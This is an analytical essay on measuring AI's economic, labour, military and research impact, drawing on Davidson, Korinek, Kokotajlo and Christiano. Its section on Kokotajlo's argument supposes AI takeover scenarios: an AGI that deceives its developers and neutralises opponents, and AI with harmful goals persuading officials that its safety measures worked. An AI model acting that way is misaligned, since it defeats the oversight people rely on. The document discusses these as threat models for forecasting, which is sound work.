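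The measure is also very sensitive to its assumptions. Each percentage point added to the assumed interest rate lowers the measure's yearly growth by a point, and Trammell and Jones report that a rate four points above the yield on Treasury bills would turn the gain since 1940 into a fall of more than half. Even on their main assumptions, welfare has fallen by 0.5% a year since 1980, or about a fifth in total, over a period that includes the spread of personal computers and the internet. Pethokoukis also quotes their warning that people may have become more afraid of death, for instance because fewer believe in heaven. A forecaster would probably struggle to use this measure to date the arrival of transformative AI.

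Trammell tentatively allows that real GDP growth may be a reasonable guide to how fast the world will seem to be changing. People probably notice changes more in the goods they spend more on, and chain-weighting gives those goods the most weight.

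## Unemployment and the labour share

AI's effect on output is a poor guide to its effect on workers. AI could add $5 trillion a year to the world economy while unemployment barely changed, or put millions of people out of work while adding far less. Davidson allows for a separate definition of "significant" for unemployment, but there is no standard one. It isn't obvious whether such a definition should measure lost jobs, lower wages, or a fall in the labour share of income.

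### How automation affects jobs

When AI takes over a task, the people who used to do it lose that part of their work. Economists call this displacement. Several things can offset it, including customers buying more of whatever gets cheaper. Suppose AI lets accountants work twice as fast, and they halve their fees. The country still needs as many accountants as before if customers order twice as much accounting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (Council of Economic Advisers, 2026) suggests that something like this may be happening to radiologists, whose employment is historically high even though people once expected AI to replace them. Korinek and colleagues assume a weaker response in their scenarios for the US economy. With their elasticity of 0.5, halving the fee would raise orders by about 41%, and the country would need about 29% fewer accountants.

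New kinds of work can also replace the old. The Council notes that farming's share of US employment fell from 43% in 1860 to 1.2% in 2015, and that most Americans now work in jobs created since 1940. But new work doesn't always appear fast enough. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose estimates Korinek and colleagues use, estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones between 1947 and 1987 but replaced only about half of those automated between 1987 and 2017.

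Even when there are enough new jobs, people need time to find them:

extra unemployment ≈ share of workers displaced per year × years each one spends looking for work

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers over ten years, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). If the job losses were spread evenly over that period and each worker took three months to find a new job, unemployment would be about 0.2 percentage points higher. If each search took eight months, it would be 0.6 points higher. If all the job losses came within three years, perhaps because a recession pushed employers to cut costs, eight-month searches would add two points.

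Workers displaced by AI could well take a long time to find new jobs. Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Workforce in motion* that about 11 million Americans may have to leave declining occupations, and that only one in seven of them could move into a growing one with little or no retraining. UA.News' *Goldman Sachs finds longer job searches after loss of AI-vulnerable jobs* reports that since 2025, workers probably displaced by AI have taken about a month longer to find work than other people who lost their jobs. Goldman inferred who these workers were from their occupation and industry, because the survey it used didn't record whether AI caused a job loss.

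### The Anthropic Institute's labour results

Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. "Cognitive" workers, 62% of the total, have management, professional, sales or office jobs, and AI affects only them. When they lose their jobs, most have to look for work in the other group, which includes builders, drivers and care workers.

| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
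| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive employment, change since mid-2026 | 0% | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | – | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |

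Unemployment is high in the extreme scenario because displaced workers switch jobs slowly. Cognitive occupations shed workers equal to about 13% of the labour force, but by 2030 other occupations have taken on only about 5 percentage points of that, and the remaining 8 points are extra unemployment. In the substantial scenario, cognitive occupations shed only about 2.3% of the labour force, and roughly two-thirds of those people have found other work by 2030.

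Korinek and colleagues estimate from past data that a cognitive worker's search for a job in the other group is only 17% as effective as that of someone who already belongs there. They keep this figure in the modest scenario but lower it to 8% in the substantial scenario and 4% in the extreme one, partly because managers and professionals switch less easily than sales and office staff, and because switching is presumably harder when many people try it at once. The two lower figures are assumptions, since AI hasn't yet displaced enough people to measure how well they switch.

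The model also leaves out some effects that could matter. It doesn't include the jobs lost when unemployed people cut their spending, so its estimate of unemployment is probably too low. But it also leaves out people who would give up looking for work, which would lower the official rate.

The fall in the labour share is easier to reproduce, because the wages for automated work go to owners of capital instead:

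fall in labour share ≈ 60% × share of work automated × (1 − new tasks per automated task)

In the extreme scenario, AI automates 27% of all work and creates no new tasks for people, so the formula gives a fall of 16 points, compared with 15 in the full model. For the other two scenarios, the formula gives falls of 0.6 and 4 points, almost exactly the same as the full model.

A lower labour share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. In the extreme scenario they receive 45% of an economy that is about a third larger, which is almost as much money as 60% of the smaller economy. But nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital, and cognitive workers lose about as much as other workers gain.

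### Large output gains with little unemployment

Unemployment depends heavily on how quickly wages fall, because employers who can cut pay have less reason to cut staff. Korinek and colleagues assume that wages in cognitive occupations move halfway each year to the level at which everyone attached to those occupations would have a job. Changing only this assumption in the extreme scenario gives very different results.

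| Extreme scenario, 2030 | Wages adjust at once | Main assumption | Wages adjust very slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, compared with no AI | +36.6% | +32.4% | +29.2% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | −42.2% | −11.5% | +2.8% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.6% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.1% | 11.9% | 15.2% |

When wages adjust at once, AI transforms the economy. Unemployment is lower than it would have been without AI, but so are cognitive wages, by 42%. A forecaster who looked only at the unemployment rate would miss this harm to workers. Employers rarely cut pay that fast, so the first column is an extreme case.

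Goldman Sachs's forecast is a milder example. The bank expects AI to raise productivity by 15% in the United States and other developed countries. In a US economy of about $30 trillion, that would be worth $4.5 trillion a year, so the United States alone would nearly reach Davidson's threshold. If the displacement took ten years, the formula above suggests it would add well under one percentage point to the unemployment rate.

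### So-so automation

The opposite can happen when AI is barely cheaper than the people it replaces. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation". When a $95 system replaces translators who were paid $100, as in the earlier example, the translators lose $100 but the economy gains only $5.

On Davidson's figures, a fifth of the world's paid work costs about $10 trillion a year. If AI did all of that work for 5% less, employment would be enormously disrupted, but output would rise by only about $0.5 trillion a year, a tenth of his threshold. If one in twenty of the displaced workers never worked again, their lost output would cancel that gain.

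The average worker's wage can also fall if investors are slow to supply the equipment that automation needs, because the equipment's owners can then charge more. In one example, Korinek and colleagues keep the substantial scenario's assumptions about what AI can do, how much people use it and how much it saves. But they assume that most AI use replaces workers, that no new tasks appear, that switching jobs is very hard and that capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, while total labour income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP. That implies a labour share of about 52%. Keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take 84% of the gain in GDP.

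AI still saves 36% on each task in that example, so it isn't so-so automation in the narrow sense. But the example shows that workers as a whole can lose from AI that adds trillions of dollars to output.

### Levels that forecasters have named

The best-known figure comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In May 2025 he predicted that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years, as Mediafax's *AI-ul schimbă regulile, începând cu propriii săi creatori* reports, and he told the news site Axios that unemployment could reach 10–20%. Average US unemployment peaked at slightly below 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, so even the bottom of his range would exceed that peak. The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues falls within his range.

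Acemoglu expects much less, putting net job losses from AI over the next five years at "less than, say, 2-4%", according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Losses near the top of that range would still be large compared with the rise in productivity he forecast, which was less than 1% over ten years. By contrast, Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million US jobs in five years, or about 15% of the labour force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *A New Group Wants to Help People Adapt* (2026). The article also quotes Gina Raimondo, a former commerce secretary, warning of unemployment high enough to destabilise American democracy, though she doesn't say how high that would be.

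None of these people offers their figure as a definition of "significant", and the figures aren't directly comparable. Someone who loses a job to AI and finds another two months later counts towards Goldman's 9% but not Acemoglu's net losses, and counts towards the unemployment rate for only those two months.

### What each measure would detect

| Measure | What it would detect | What it could miss |
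|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | People who lose their jobs and keep looking | People who stop looking, or take a worse job |
| Employment rate | People without work, whether or not they are looking | Lower pay; AI's effect can be confused with retirement |
| Hiring in exposed occupations | Early effects, especially on young people | Whether they find work elsewhere |
| Wages | Losses among people who keep their jobs | People without jobs; the average can rise if low-paid workers lose theirs |
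| Labour share | Income moving from workers to owners of capital | Income moving from some workers to others |

The labour share comes closest to measuring what so-so automation does to workers as a group, but it also changes for other reasons. It fell by slightly more than four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, before generative AI. A similar fall within four years, as in the substantial scenario, would be much harder to explain without AI.

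Hiring should react sooner than unemployment, because a company can stop recruiting without dismissing anyone. Hiring is also the hardest measure to interpret, since companies stop recruiting whenever they expect weak demand.

### The US labour market in late 2026

The US unemployment rate shows no sign of a large effect from AI so far. It was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, and new claims for unemployment benefits had just reached their lowest level in more than 57 years, according to The Straits Times' *US economy unexpectedly shed jobs in November; unemployment rate falls to 4%*. In Barchart's *Billionaire Sam Altman Says OpenAI Was ‘Pretty Wrong’ About AI Jobs* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, says he had wrongly expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by now.

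But the rate fell mainly because the labour force shrank. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November* puts the decline at about 1.04 million people over the year, and economists cite retirements and tighter immigration rules. If all of those people had stayed in the labour force and been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 4.6%. That is also the rate in the substantial scenario for 2030, and it is only 0.1 percentage points above the actual rate in November 2025. The unemployment rate could therefore stay within its recent range even if AI raised US output by 8%.

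Companies have also attributed few layoffs to AI. Goldman Sachs has recorded 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. By comparison, US employers laid off 1.6 million people in October alone, according to Missoula Current's *Job gains shrivel in November as people flee labor market* (2026).

These counts depend on the reasons employers give for layoffs, and the totals can change abruptly. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) cites a separate count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which job cuts attributed to AI fell from 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November. AI's real effect on employers presumably didn't vary that much. Both counts also leave out jobs that companies never filled. Against these losses, Goldman estimates that data centres have created 319,000 construction jobs beyond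 the normal trend since 2022.

An OECD survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries avoids part of this problem by comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of the companies using AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of the others. This is decent evidence against widespread job losses, but it is weaker than it looks because growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI.

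The effects are clearer in particular occupations. Boesler's *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI* examines 18 occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had identified as exposed. Their total employment fell by 0.2% in the year to May 2025, while US employment overall rose by 0.8%. Excluding medical secretaries, whose numbers are growing because healthcare is growing, employment in the group fell by 1.6%. Customer service lost 130,000 jobs, or 4.8%.

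*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) finds an effect on pay but no detectable effect on employment. Across 321 occupations, real wage growth since 2023 has been weaker in those where people use AI most. The paper estimates the loss at $28 billion a year for 5.8 million workers, or roughly $4,800 each. That is a serious loss for the people affected, but only about 0.1% of US output.

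The largest figure in the debate is a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs relative to the 2005–2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) cites it from a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a retraining organisation that Raimondo co-founded and whose partners include Anthropic and Microsoft. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to a lack of hiring rather than to layoffs, so neither layoff count would include it.

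Whether AI is the cause is disputed, and the report itself is cautious. In industries that use AI widely, entry-level job postings were 3–8% below their average for 2021–2026, while in the broader economy they had hardly changed, which fits the AI explanation. But higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom could also have reduced white-collar hiring. These causes more likely explain at least the early part of the decline, since in April 2023 ChatGPT was only five months old and few companies had reorganised around it. The size of the shortfall also depends on the assumed trend, and there would be no shortfall if white-collar employment would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI.

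If interest rates were the main cause, white-collar hiring should recover once they fall. This can't be tested yet, because the Federal Reserve will probably raise rates again in December, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. loses jobs, but unemployment falls to 4%* (2026). Until rates fall, the best evidence may come from comparing occupations that are equally sensitive to interest rates but differ in how much of their work AI can do.

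## Military and political power

Davidson also names military power as an area that may need its own definition of "significant", but he hasn't worked one out. In the *Takeoff speeds report* he only roughly describes a military takeoff as running from the time AI makes a significant difference until it sends military abilities "through the roof". He suggests this might not happen at the same speed as other kinds of takeoff. For example, a lack of physical equipment could limit how much AGI speeds up technology without preventing whoever controls the AGI from gaining a huge military advantage.

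AI could make existing forces more effective without much new equipment, by breaking into enemy networks, planning operations or finding targets. These tasks mostly take thinking and computing power, but occupying a country would still take soldiers or robots.

### From a changed balance to world domination

Military power depends on how countries compare, which the sum of their GDPs doesn't show. SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, reports how much each country spent on its military in 2025 and what share of GDP that was. These figures imply a GDP of about $31 trillion for the United States and $20 trillion for China, a ratio of 1.6. If AI added $5 trillion to the two economies combined, world GDP would be the same however they split the gain, but the ratio could change. It would stay at 1.6 if they split the gain in proportion to their GDP, rise to 1.8 if the United States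 got all of it, and fall to 1.2 if China did.

AI could change how armies fight without changing who would win, if rivals adopted it equally quickly. It would matter more if it let one country win a war it would otherwise have lost, or get its way by threatening war. For example, if AI let one nuclear power track all of another's missile submarines, the second country could no longer count on being able to retaliate, and would be in a much weaker position even without a war. It seems reasonable to define "significant" military impact as a shift of that kind.

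The most extreme case is Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage (DSA), which Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* describes as having the capability to take over the world. A government, a company or an AI system could have that capability and never use it. Kokotajlo thinks a gradual takeoff doesn't rule out such an advantage, although he found a serious flaw in one of his original arguments and revised it.

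Political power is even harder to quantify. If a ruler replaced police officers and civil servants with obedient AI systems, far fewer people could refuse an order. That could be a historic change in how the country worked, but GDP might hardly change.

### GDP, net resources and military spending

Beckley, in *The Power of Nations*, argues that gross measures such as GDP and population give a misleading picture of a country's power. He prefers net resources, meaning a country's assets minus its liabilities. A large, poor country uses much of its output to feed and police its own people, so it has less left to compete with other countries. As a rough proxy for net resources, Beckley multiplies GDP by GDP per person.

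The table applies this proxy and two simpler measures to three pairs of rivals. The GDP ratios come from SIPRI's figures, and the middle column also uses approximate populations.

| 2025 | GDP | GDP × GDP per person | Military spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States compared with China | 1.6 times | 10 times | 2.8 times |
| Russia compared with Ukraine | 12 times | about 35 times | 2.3 times |
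| Israel compared with Iran | 1.8 times | about 28 times | 6.5 times |

The first two measures fit the war in Ukraine poorly. Russia's economy was 12 times as large as Ukraine's and its net resources were 35 times as large, so by either measure it should have won easily. The gap in military spending fits the long stalemate much better. The true gap in resources was probably even smaller, because SIPRI counts military aid to Ukraine as spending by the donors.

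But military spending partly reflects the war itself. Ukraine spent 40% of its GDP on its military in 2025, and 16 times as much as in 2016 after adjusting for inflation. Spending measures what a country is doing now, while GDP is better for judging what it could do if it had to. Spending can also change for reasons that have little to do with a country's own forces. The United States spent 7.5% less in 2025, mainly because it cut military aid to other countries. Together with a 7.4% rise in China's spending, this lowered the ratio of US to Chinese spending from 3.2 to 2.8.

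These measures capture little about technology. SIPRI notes that Russia has turned to large numbers of cheaper weapons, and that drones have partly made up for its losses of aircraft and armoured vehicles. If a cheap drone does the job of an expensive aircraft, an army can become stronger on the same budget.

### How little a military revolution might add to GDP

The world spent $2.9 trillion on its armed forces in 2025, or 2.5% of gross world product (GWP). Davidson's $5 trillion threshold is 1.7 times as large. Even if AI caused every government to double its military budget, and all the extra spending were additional output, GWP would rise by much less than $5 trillion.

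Changing the balance of power could cost far less. China would need to spend another $618 billion a year, about 0.5% of GWP, to match US military spending. That would bring its military spending to 4.8% of its GDP, well below Russia's 7.5%. If China moved workers and factories from civilian to military production, its total output might barely change.

AI that improved armies without raising their budgets would be even harder to find in the statistics. National defence has no market price, so statisticians mostly value it at what it costs to provide. Suppose AI made US forces as effective as they would be with a 50% larger budget. Buying the same improvement without AI would cost $477 billion a year, but recorded defence output would not rise unless the actual cost of defence did.

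Nuclear weapons are the obvious precedent. The Manhattan Project cost the United States about $2 billion over roughly four years, when the country was producing about $200 billion a year. The United States therefore spent about a quarter of 1% of its output to build a weapon that changed relations between all the major powers.

A forecaster could instead set a military threshold by analogy with Davidson's 5% of world output. AI would then be significant once armies would have to spend 5% more, or about $144 billion a year, to do as well without it. This measure would be more sensitive than GDP, but it still wouldn't show who benefits. If every army gained 5%, the balance between them would not change.

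### AI targeting in the Iran war

AI sped up military work on a large scale in the US air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Planners used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines satellite images with other intelligence. In earlier conflicts, staff could spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but much of this work took minutes with Maven, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which cites Bloomberg.

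This is very small in economic terms. If Maven saved five hours of staff time on each of 1,000 targets, and an hour cost $100, the saving would be $500,000, which is about what the US economy produces in half a second.

AI's military effect is harder to judge. The United States spent about 129 times as much on its military as Iran did in 2025, so it would presumably have had overwhelming air power without any AI. The number of targets also can't show how many the US could have struck if people had prepared the target lists by hand.

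On the first day, they struck an elementary school in the city of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that 123 children were killed, while a UN-backed mission counted more than 150 dead in all. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* explains that an intelligence analyst reportedly noted changes at the site in 2019 but entered them into a system not connected to the main targeting database.

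How much AI contributed is disputed. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. They also blamed the order to launch an overwhelming assault, which left less time for checks, and cuts to the teams that work to prevent civilian deaths. Nobody from those teams had reviewed the site, according to Zee News. Palantir says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

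The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has not released the full investigation, and that nothing reported so far establishes that AI independently decided to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, says people made the final decisions. The speed of targeting is a poor measure of military impact on its own, because a count of targets struck in 24 hours includes the school.

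### Kokotajlo's argument against GDP

Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that AI might decide who controls the future before it noticeably speeds up economic growth. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The date that matters most is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI.
2. Faster growth would be an effect of better AI. Other possible causes, such as fusion power or space mining, are unlikely to have this effect within twenty years.
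3. A point of no return caused by AI would also be an effect of better AI.
4. The abilities that speed up the economy may differ from the abilities that bring about the point of no return, so AI systems may acquire them at different times.
5. The delay between having an ability and seeing its effect may also differ.

Either the point of no return or faster economic growth could therefore come first. Suppose AI that could transform the economy appears in 2030, but companies need six years to build the factories and robots to use it. AI that could seize power appears in 2033 and needs only one year to do so. The point of no return then comes in 2034 and faster growth in 2036, even though the economically useful AI was ready three years before the dangerous one.

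The point of no return could come without any dramatic event, such as when developers finish training a system. It could also come years before anyone builds an AI that could take over, if people have already lost the political fight over how to control AI. Kokotajlo expects it to be an extended period rather than a single day.

The five steps are fairly hard to dispute, but they show only that growth is an unreliable guide to the point of no return. Kokotajlo needs particular scenarios to argue that the point of no return will probably come first. He offers these scenarios as possibilities and says his arguments aren't conclusive.

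In one scenario, AI carries out a political or military takeover. Replacing workers throughout the economy requires AI that costs less than they do, but a single very capable system could be worth running at $1 million a day if it were secretly directing a political faction. That would cost $365 million a year, or about 0.0003% of world output. Kokotajlo also notes that conquest can be quick, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

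An AI takeover might not require force. If AI with harmful goals can persuade officials that its safety measures worked and that critics of those measures are paranoid, it can wait while its position improves. Many respected people would probably be saying the same thing already, so the AI would only have to support them. People could also cause this outcome, for instance if a company or government that dismissed the risk used its AI to persuade others to dismiss it too.

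In a third scenario, rival superpowers keep their best AI secret. Growth could speed up if they sold it, but they don't, so GDP doesn't reflect how far the technology has advanced.

### Slow takeoff without GDP

Kokotajlo would also stop using growth to define takeoff speed. He looks at the period leading up to the first major point at which people could lose control, and calls takeoff slower the more fully that period meets five conditions:

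- **Warning shots:** AI causes smaller failures that people can learn from before any catastrophic one.
- **Heterogeneity:** the important AI systems differ from each other, instead of all being adapted from one model.
- **Risk awareness:** many more people are much more worried about AI.
- **Multipolarity:** many projects share in the progress, instead of a few.
- **Craziness:** important things are happening fast, and new technology has made the strategic situation different from what people expected.

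This definition can differ from Christiano's doubling test in both directions. Suppose useful robots and self-driving cars exist but take years to spread. Everyone can see how profitable AI is becoming, many projects compete, and there have been several alarming failures. Takeoff is slow by the five conditions. Then someone builds an AGI that deceives its developers and quickly neutralises its opponents. Research speeds up so much that growth jumps from 3% a year to 300% without a period of 30% growth in between, so takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

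In the opposite case, a government takes over its country's large computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. That is a thousand times Davidson's estimate for running a human brain's worth of computation. The AGI would be too expensive for most office work, but a government could run 100 copies around the clock for about $8.8 billion a year, less than 1% of US military spending. The AGI soon neutralises its opposition. Because it is so expensive, the economy speeds up gradually, and output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. This counts as slow under Christiano's test, although almost nobody had any warning.

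Kokotajlo's conditions are closer to the reasons people care about takeoff speed, but they are much harder to apply. He gives no rule for how worried people must be or how different the AI systems must be. People may also not recognise the point of no return until long afterwards, so forecasters would struggle to agree on which period to examine. He accepts this imprecision and thinks it is better to sharpen a relevant definition than to start with a precise but irrelevant one.

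He suggests the stock-market value of the leading AI projects as a significantly better measure than GWP. Investors can respond to what they expect AI to do, so valuations could rise years before output does. But this measure wouldn't help much if a government kept the most capable systems secret.

### The European conquests as a precedent

Kokotajlo's main historical example is the rise of the European empires. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, controlled the oceans, and had ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and on his reading of Roodman's data, world growth didn't pick up much until about 1850. It was unclear in the year 1000 which part of the world would come to dominate the rest, but he thinks that by 1700 it was clear that Europe would and that other societies could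 do little about it.

One reply to this argument is that growth had already sped up in the conquering countries. The table gives yearly population growth, using the Maddison Project's historical data for the two countries and less certain estimates for the world. Population is a rough substitute for output here, because most extra output at the time went to feeding more people.

| | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
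|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

Even the UK's 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. A population growing at that rate for 6,000 years would multiply more than 4,000-fold, whereas common estimates of world population growth between 5000 BCE and 1000 CE are closer to 50-fold. The output figures in Christiano's *Hyperbolic growth* also fit this reply. Most of the unusually fast doubling that ended in 1765 came before the Industrial Revolution, so the world economy was probably already growing faster than its earlier trend in 1700.

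Kokotajlo answered that 1700 was about the first time anyone could have noticed a new, faster kind of growth in the figures, and that by then the outcome was no longer in doubt. But he conceded that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought.

Spain seems to be the best case for Kokotajlo's side. It conquered Mexico and Peru in the early 16th century, yet its population grew hardly any faster over the next two centuries than over the previous five. The conquests may also have caused some of the growth that followed, by giving Europeans new land and crops. If so, some of that growth was a delayed effect of the change in power. Still, this is one episode with poor data, and Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on it.

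### The case for GDP

Christiano expects the economy to change before anyone gains overwhelming power. He argues that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and that a somewhat worse version of AGI would have almost as large an impact as AGI itself. AI that can make the economy grow by 50% a year should therefore come before AI that can make it grow by 100%, probably by several years. He considers growth a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages.

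He acknowledges that nuclear weapons are the biggest historical exception to this pattern. The exception matters more for military power than for jobs or incomes, because nuclear weapons were also the most important military invention of the last century. No series of weaker atomic bombs came first, so Japan could not have foreseen the attacks of 1945 from their effect on the economy.

Ding and Dafoe argue in *Engines of power* that theories of military innovation focus too much on narrow inventions such as nuclear weapons and aircraft carriers, and that general-purpose technologies such as steam engines, electricity and computers may have mattered more. These technologies strengthened militaries broadly but after a delay, partly by raising productivity in the rest of the economy. If AI is mainly like electricity, its economic gains should arrive before most of its military ones. But if one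 AI capability, such as disabling an enemy's computer networks, is more like the atomic bomb, there may be no sign of it in GDP beforehand.

Christiano and Kokotajlo also disagree about how long AI will take to affect growth. Christiano thinks companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier ones, so even a system that is soon obsolete could have time to change the economy. Kokotajlo expects factories, testing and established competitors to cause years of delay. Past technologies support Kokotajlo's view. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation, which can lower output at first. AI could be different if it does much of the reorganising itself.

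AI companies' sales give some evidence about whether takeoff will be slow or fast. In 2023, one defender of slow takeoff suggested treating the fast-takeoff view as a prediction that AI's yearly revenue before explosive growth would peak between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. Generative AI sales have since reached nearly $200 billion a year, which is 4.3 of the six steps. On this reasoning, the evidence now favours slow takeoff by a factor of about 3.5. But a critic objected that someone can believe in a sudden takeoff without predicting anything about the sales of weaker systems. The exact factor therefore means little, but the growth of these systems into a large business without any AI taking over is still some evidence for slow takeoff.

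### Whether $5 trillion would come early enough

Kokotajlo's argument is about a larger economic change than Davidson's lower threshold. He uses "faster growth" to mean something like 9% a year or more for the world economy, and guesses that this might require automating about 30% of human tasks. He thinks that by then AI could also have automated enough tasks to cause at least one kind of point of no return. Under Davidson's conversion, AI that did 30% of cognitive tasks would add about $15 trillion a year, having passed $5 trillion at about 10%.

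The $5 trillion threshold could give a warning even if Kokotajlo is right about growth. In their exchange, his critic compared the European precedent to a US economy that doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, with people recognising the change only at the end. Kokotajlo found that scenario plausible. If the US economy would otherwise have grown by 2% a year, AI would be adding $5 trillion a year by the sixth year of the first doubling. Someone estimating AI's contribution directly would notice the change well over a decade before someone waiting for the second doubling to finish.

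AI would add $5 trillion a year before it could disempower humanity only if economically useful systems arrived first and companies used them. In the scenarios with secret AI or a single very expensive system, AI might not reach that threshold in time. Davidson's estimate of a 15% chance that AI could disempower humanity before adding even $3 trillion a year allows for such cases.

Davidson cites Kokotajlo's critique and concedes that GDP lags behind capabilities. The capability measures he reports alongside GDP also let forecasters judge each area separately. For example, a forecaster who knows that AI can do half of all cognitive tasks can consider what that means for a navy and for a hospital, whereas a figure for AI's contribution to GDP combines the two.

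He also suggests measuring the time between AI that blatantly seeks power and AI that would cause an existential catastrophe if it had the wrong goals. That interval is more relevant to Kokotajlo's worry than any growth rate, but Davidson's model can't predict it directly. Governments may also hide the evidence forecasters need. Russia's military budgets, for example, have become less transparent. According to SIPRI, a category of classified spending grew from about 73% of the country's national defence budget in 2024 to 79% in 2025.

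## Technological progress

Technology is the last area for which Davidson allows a separate definition of "significant". GDP reflects a discovery only once people use it to produce something, so a forecaster who cares about the pace of discovery needs another measure. The main candidates are how much thinking AI adds to research, how many years of past progress researchers now achieve in one year, TFP growth, and counts of results or patents.

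### AI's contribution to cognitive output

In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson defines cognitive output as the rate of progress in software research and other work people do by thinking, such as mathematics and strategy. He measures it as the number of remote workers needed to make the same progress without AI. AI's "value add" is the combined output of people and AI divided by what the same people would produce alone. He suggests measuring takeoff by how long the value add takes to rise from 2x to 10x.

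Suppose a company has 500 software researchers, and with AI they make as much progress in a month as 1,000 would without it. AI's value add is then 2x, and it reaches 10x when the same 500 researchers match 5,000. "Without AI" means without any AI developed after 2020, since people were already using older systems.

Until AI can do every cognitive task, people and AI depend on each other's work, so it is hard to say which produced what. Davidson's ratio avoids this problem by comparing totals, but nobody can observe how many people the same work would have taken without AI.

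With a value add of 2 times, progress is less than twice as fast, because extra researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. If progress rose with the square root of the number of researchers, for example, doubling its pace would take four times as many researchers, or AI with a value add of 4 times. A value add of 2 times would speed progress up by only 41%.

### Years of progress, productivity and counts

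Comparing the current pace with an earlier one is simpler. If an index of battery performance used to rise by 5 points a year and now rises by 10, researchers are achieving two years of past progress in each calendar year. This comparison requires a good index and a representative earlier period, and it doesn't show whether AI caused the change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several trend lines by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of AI capabilities. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, but people might have invented these models without help from AI.

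TFP growth covers every technology in use, and one definition of transformative AI is based on it. But it doesn't reflect a discovery until producers adopt it.

Counts of output, such as patents or code, are the easiest figures to collect and probably the easiest to misread. A company could use AI to file ten patents for an invention that it would once have covered with one. The same increase in code can also result from very different changes in coding speed and time spent coding. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, modelled what it would mean for Anthropic's researchers to be producing eight times as much code. If code is a poor substitute for the rest of their work, they must be coding at least 23 times as fast and spending about a third as much time on it, which makes them 2.75 times as productive overall. If code is a very good substitute, they could be coding only 4.2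 times as fast and spending almost twice as long on it.

### Bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a collection of tasks, much as the models of automation described earlier treat the whole economy. The effect of AI depends on how many of the tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold up the rest. If machines became unlimitedly productive at every task they do, research on a fixed budget would speed up by a factor of

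[1 ÷ (labour's share of research spending × share of human tasks that people still do)]^(1/(1 − σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Labour's share of research spending is about two-thirds in official US and OECD figures. The table applies the formula to three elasticities.

| Share of human research tasks that AI takes over | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
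| None | 1.7 times | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
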